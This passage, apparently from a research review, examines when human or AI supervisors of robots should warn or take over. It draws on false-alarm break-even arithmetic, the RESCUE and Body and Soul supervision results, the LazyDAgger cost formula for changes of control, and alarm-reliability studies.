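| Warns and slows the robot, takes over in 30 | 14 | 6 | 8 | 10% |
| Warns, then takes over immediately in all 100 | 16 | 16 | 0 | 20% |

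The reply holds for a warning that doesn't change the robot's speed, as long as the supervisor keeps watching and often decides not to take over. The reply fails if the supervisor takes over after every press, because the warning then only adds a step before the takeover. A warning that slows the robot falls between these two cases. In this example, it rescues two more runs than an ordinary warning but spoils four more, so it would be worth having only if it rescued more or spoiled fewer.

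Nobody appears to have measured whether pressing a warn button makes people more likely to take over afterwards. It might, if people who have signalled trouble then look for evidence that they were right.

### How many false alarms can a robot afford?

The nearest evidence from robots comes from simulation. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) saved the complete state of a simulated robot arm at regular points in each run, then restarted the arm from those points to compare the outcomes of carrying on, following a scripted recovery, or stopping and resetting.

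Resetting after an alarm left little room for mistakes. Even a perfect detector, which recognised every failing run at its first step, could afford to interrupt only 2.0% to 3.3% of good runs before it did more harm than good. The arithmetic for one of the two policies shows why. The researchers set the cost of a typical successful run at a tenth of a reset. A failed run used up all 220 available steps, so stopping it at the start saved about 0.23 resets. Interrupting a good run cost about 1.24 resets, since the robot had to be reset and begin the task again. About 14% of runs failed, so there were 6.3 good runs for every failure, and the perfect detector broke even when it interrupted a fraction

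0.23 / (6.3 × 1.24)

of them, or 2.9%. A real detector, which raised an alarm when the arm had stopped making progress, interrupted 7.25% of good runs. It also noticed failures late, so it could afford only 1.0%.

Alarms did less harm when they started the scripted recovery, in which the robot paused, sometimes opened its gripper, backed away and then tried again. The extra harm was between a third and a thirteenth of that caused by a reset. Even so, no detector was clearly better than leaving the robot alone on the main tests. As the break-even rule would predict, one detector did more good than harm in some tests of a deliberately weakened policy, which failed more often. Preparing a hand controller should do even less harm than the scripted recovery.

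These figures don't apply directly to the mug. Every failure in the simulations was a run that ran out of time, so the figures don't account for breakage. If a failure breaks a mug as well as wasting time, the supervisor can accept many more false alarms.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also found that acting earlier can only help if a suitable response exists. In 33 of 66 failures by one policy, the scripted recovery had a good chance of success from at least one saved point, while carrying on did in only 14. In 32 of the failures, neither was likely to work from any point, so even the earliest warning that triggered either would have been useless. A person might have rescued some of these runs. The script could also do damage, since with the weakened policy, fewer failures were recoverable with the script than by carrying on.

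Some evidence also supported acting early. In the 14 failures where carrying on could have worked at some point, the last such point typically came soon after the first grasp attempt. When the robot later dropped the object, that point came a median of 34 steps before the drop, so a supervisor who waits for a visible accident would often be too late.

### When the robot gets help and still fails

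Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Body and Soul*, studied what happens after a supervisor steps in, though their supervisor was an AI model. In their system, RoboHarness-Zero, a policy controls the robot's arm while GPT-6 Astra checks the camera images, by default after every eight seconds of motion. If the robot has made no progress on the current step, GPT-6 Astra can reword the instruction. GPT-6 Astra can also take over the robot for a limited time after two failed attempts, such as two missed grasps, or sooner if the robot drops something or picks up the wrong object.

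They ran a policy called Xiaomi-Robotics-1 on 200 simulated household scenes, with and without the supervisor.

| | Policy alone succeeded | Policy alone failed |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded with supervision | 104 | 37 |
| Failed with supervision | 11 | 48 |

Supervision raised the success rate from 57.5% to 70.5%. It rescued 44% of the policy's failures and lost 10% of its successes. At those rates, supervision helps only if the policy fails more than about 18% of the time, and this one failed 42.5% of the time. If the policy already succeeded 95% of the time and the supervisor rescued failures at the same rate, supervision would do more harm than good once it lost more than about 2% of the successes. A habit of stepping in that helps at the start of training could therefore become harmful as the robot improves.

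The model intervened in all 11 lost successes and in 46 of the 48 scenes that failed both times. Shen and colleagues conclude that supervision broke down after the model intervened, not before. In three of the lost successes, a corrective grasp missed and the takeover software kept the gripper closed, so the robot couldn't try again. In another, the model told the robot to fetch a spatula it was already using to stir corn.

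This suggests that timing isn't always the main problem. A warn button wouldn't help much if the supervisor stepped in soon enough but then missed the grasp, or handed back control with the robot in a position from which the policy couldn't continue.

But the counts don't prove that the interventions caused the failures, because the model mostly stepped in when the robot was already in trouble. All 11 lost scenes also failed in a separate test where software repeated the original instruction at regular intervals, with no AI supervisor. The counts also don't show that the model stepped in early enough. It usually had to wait for a stall before rewording the instruction and for two failed attempts before taking over, and the researchers didn't test earlier interventions.

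### The time it takes to change control

Even successful interventions use up the supervisor's time. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, calculate the burden as

B = L·C + D.

- *D* is the number of actions that the supervisor takes while in control.
- *C* is the number of times control changes hands, in either direction.
- *L* is the time that each change takes, measured in actions. It includes dropping other work and finding out what the robot is doing.

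Ten takeovers of two actions each involve 20 changes of control. If each change takes as long as L actions, the total burden is 20L + 20. Two takeovers of ten actions each provide the same 20 actions of correction with only four changes, so the burden is 4L + 20. When L is 5, the burdens are 120 and 40.

With LazyDAgger, the robot decides when to call the supervisor. Its predecessor, SafeDAgger, often handed control back too soon and then had to call the supervisor again. LazyDAgger kept the supervisor in control until the robot's proposed actions closely matched the supervisor's. In ten trials each of smoothing and folding a cloth with a physical robot, control changed hands 21 times with LazyDAgger and 53 times with SafeDAgger. The robot succeeded eight times with LazyDAgger and twice with SafeDAgger. The supervisor took more actions with LazyDAgger (43 against 34), but in longer stretches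 that got the robot past the difficult part.

The method is now dated, but the formula still shows what a warn button could save or waste. Suppose a supervisor has ten suspicions and three turn out to be right. Taking over every time means 20 changes of control, two per takeover. Pressing the button every time and taking over only for the three real problems reduces that to six. But if the button makes the supervisor act on suspicions they would otherwise have ignored, the number of changes goes up.

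### False alarms and divided attention

Early warnings are more likely to be false, because the trouble may pass. *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* makes this point about drivers and notes that a false warning may make people less likely to respond to the next one. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes the same "cry wolf" problem with industrial alarms, which designers often set to go off at the slightest irregularity to avoid missing anything dangerous.

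False alarms also add up over a run. If someone presses needlessly with probability q each second, the chance of at least one false warning in T seconds is

1 − (1 − q)^T,

a formula that Pronovost and colleagues used for false stops. With q at 1% and a task of 30 seconds, about a quarter of good runs would include a false warning.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, measured how alarm errors affect people doing two tasks at once. Their 32 students used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key when the gauge's value left a safe range, which happened in half of the trials. Some students had no alarm, and the others had one that was perfect, gave many false alarms, or missed most failures. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

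| Help with the gauge | False alarms in 40 normal trials | Failures missed out of 40 | Ability to detect failures (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 3.03 |
| Perfect alarm | 0 | 0 | 3.20 |
| Alarm with false alarms | 32 | 0 | 2.04 |
| Alarm with misses | 0 | 32 | 2.61 |

The measure d′ is zero for someone who is guessing and rises as they get better at telling failures from normal readings. Students whose alarm often went off falsely did worse on this measure than those with no alarm. They also did worse at the joystick task than students with a perfect alarm, even before any alarm had sounded, apparently because they were checking the gauge when they could have relied on the alarm's silence. Each group had only about eight people, and a real alarm with this many errors would probably not stay in use for long.

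Other experiments had mixed results on how harmful false alarms are. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, pilots responded less to an alerting system as it gave more false alerts, but they did better at their other task, and missed dangers seemed to do more harm than false alerts. Participants in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* ignored the warning sounds whether or not they were fairly reliable. The harm from false alarms probably depends on how easily people can check an alarm and what they have to neglect while checking it.

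The closest parallel for warn buttons is a team in which one person presses and another responds. If most presses are false alarms, the second person may start responding slowly or stop responding. The same could happen to a doctor who sees automatic warnings from the vein robot, because its estimated risk also rose during some successful attempts. Supervisors who work alone know how unsure they were when they pressed, so they are less likely to be misled by their own false alarms. But they can still lose time to false alarms. For example, someone supervising four robots who presses for one and watches it for ten seconds isn't watching the other three.
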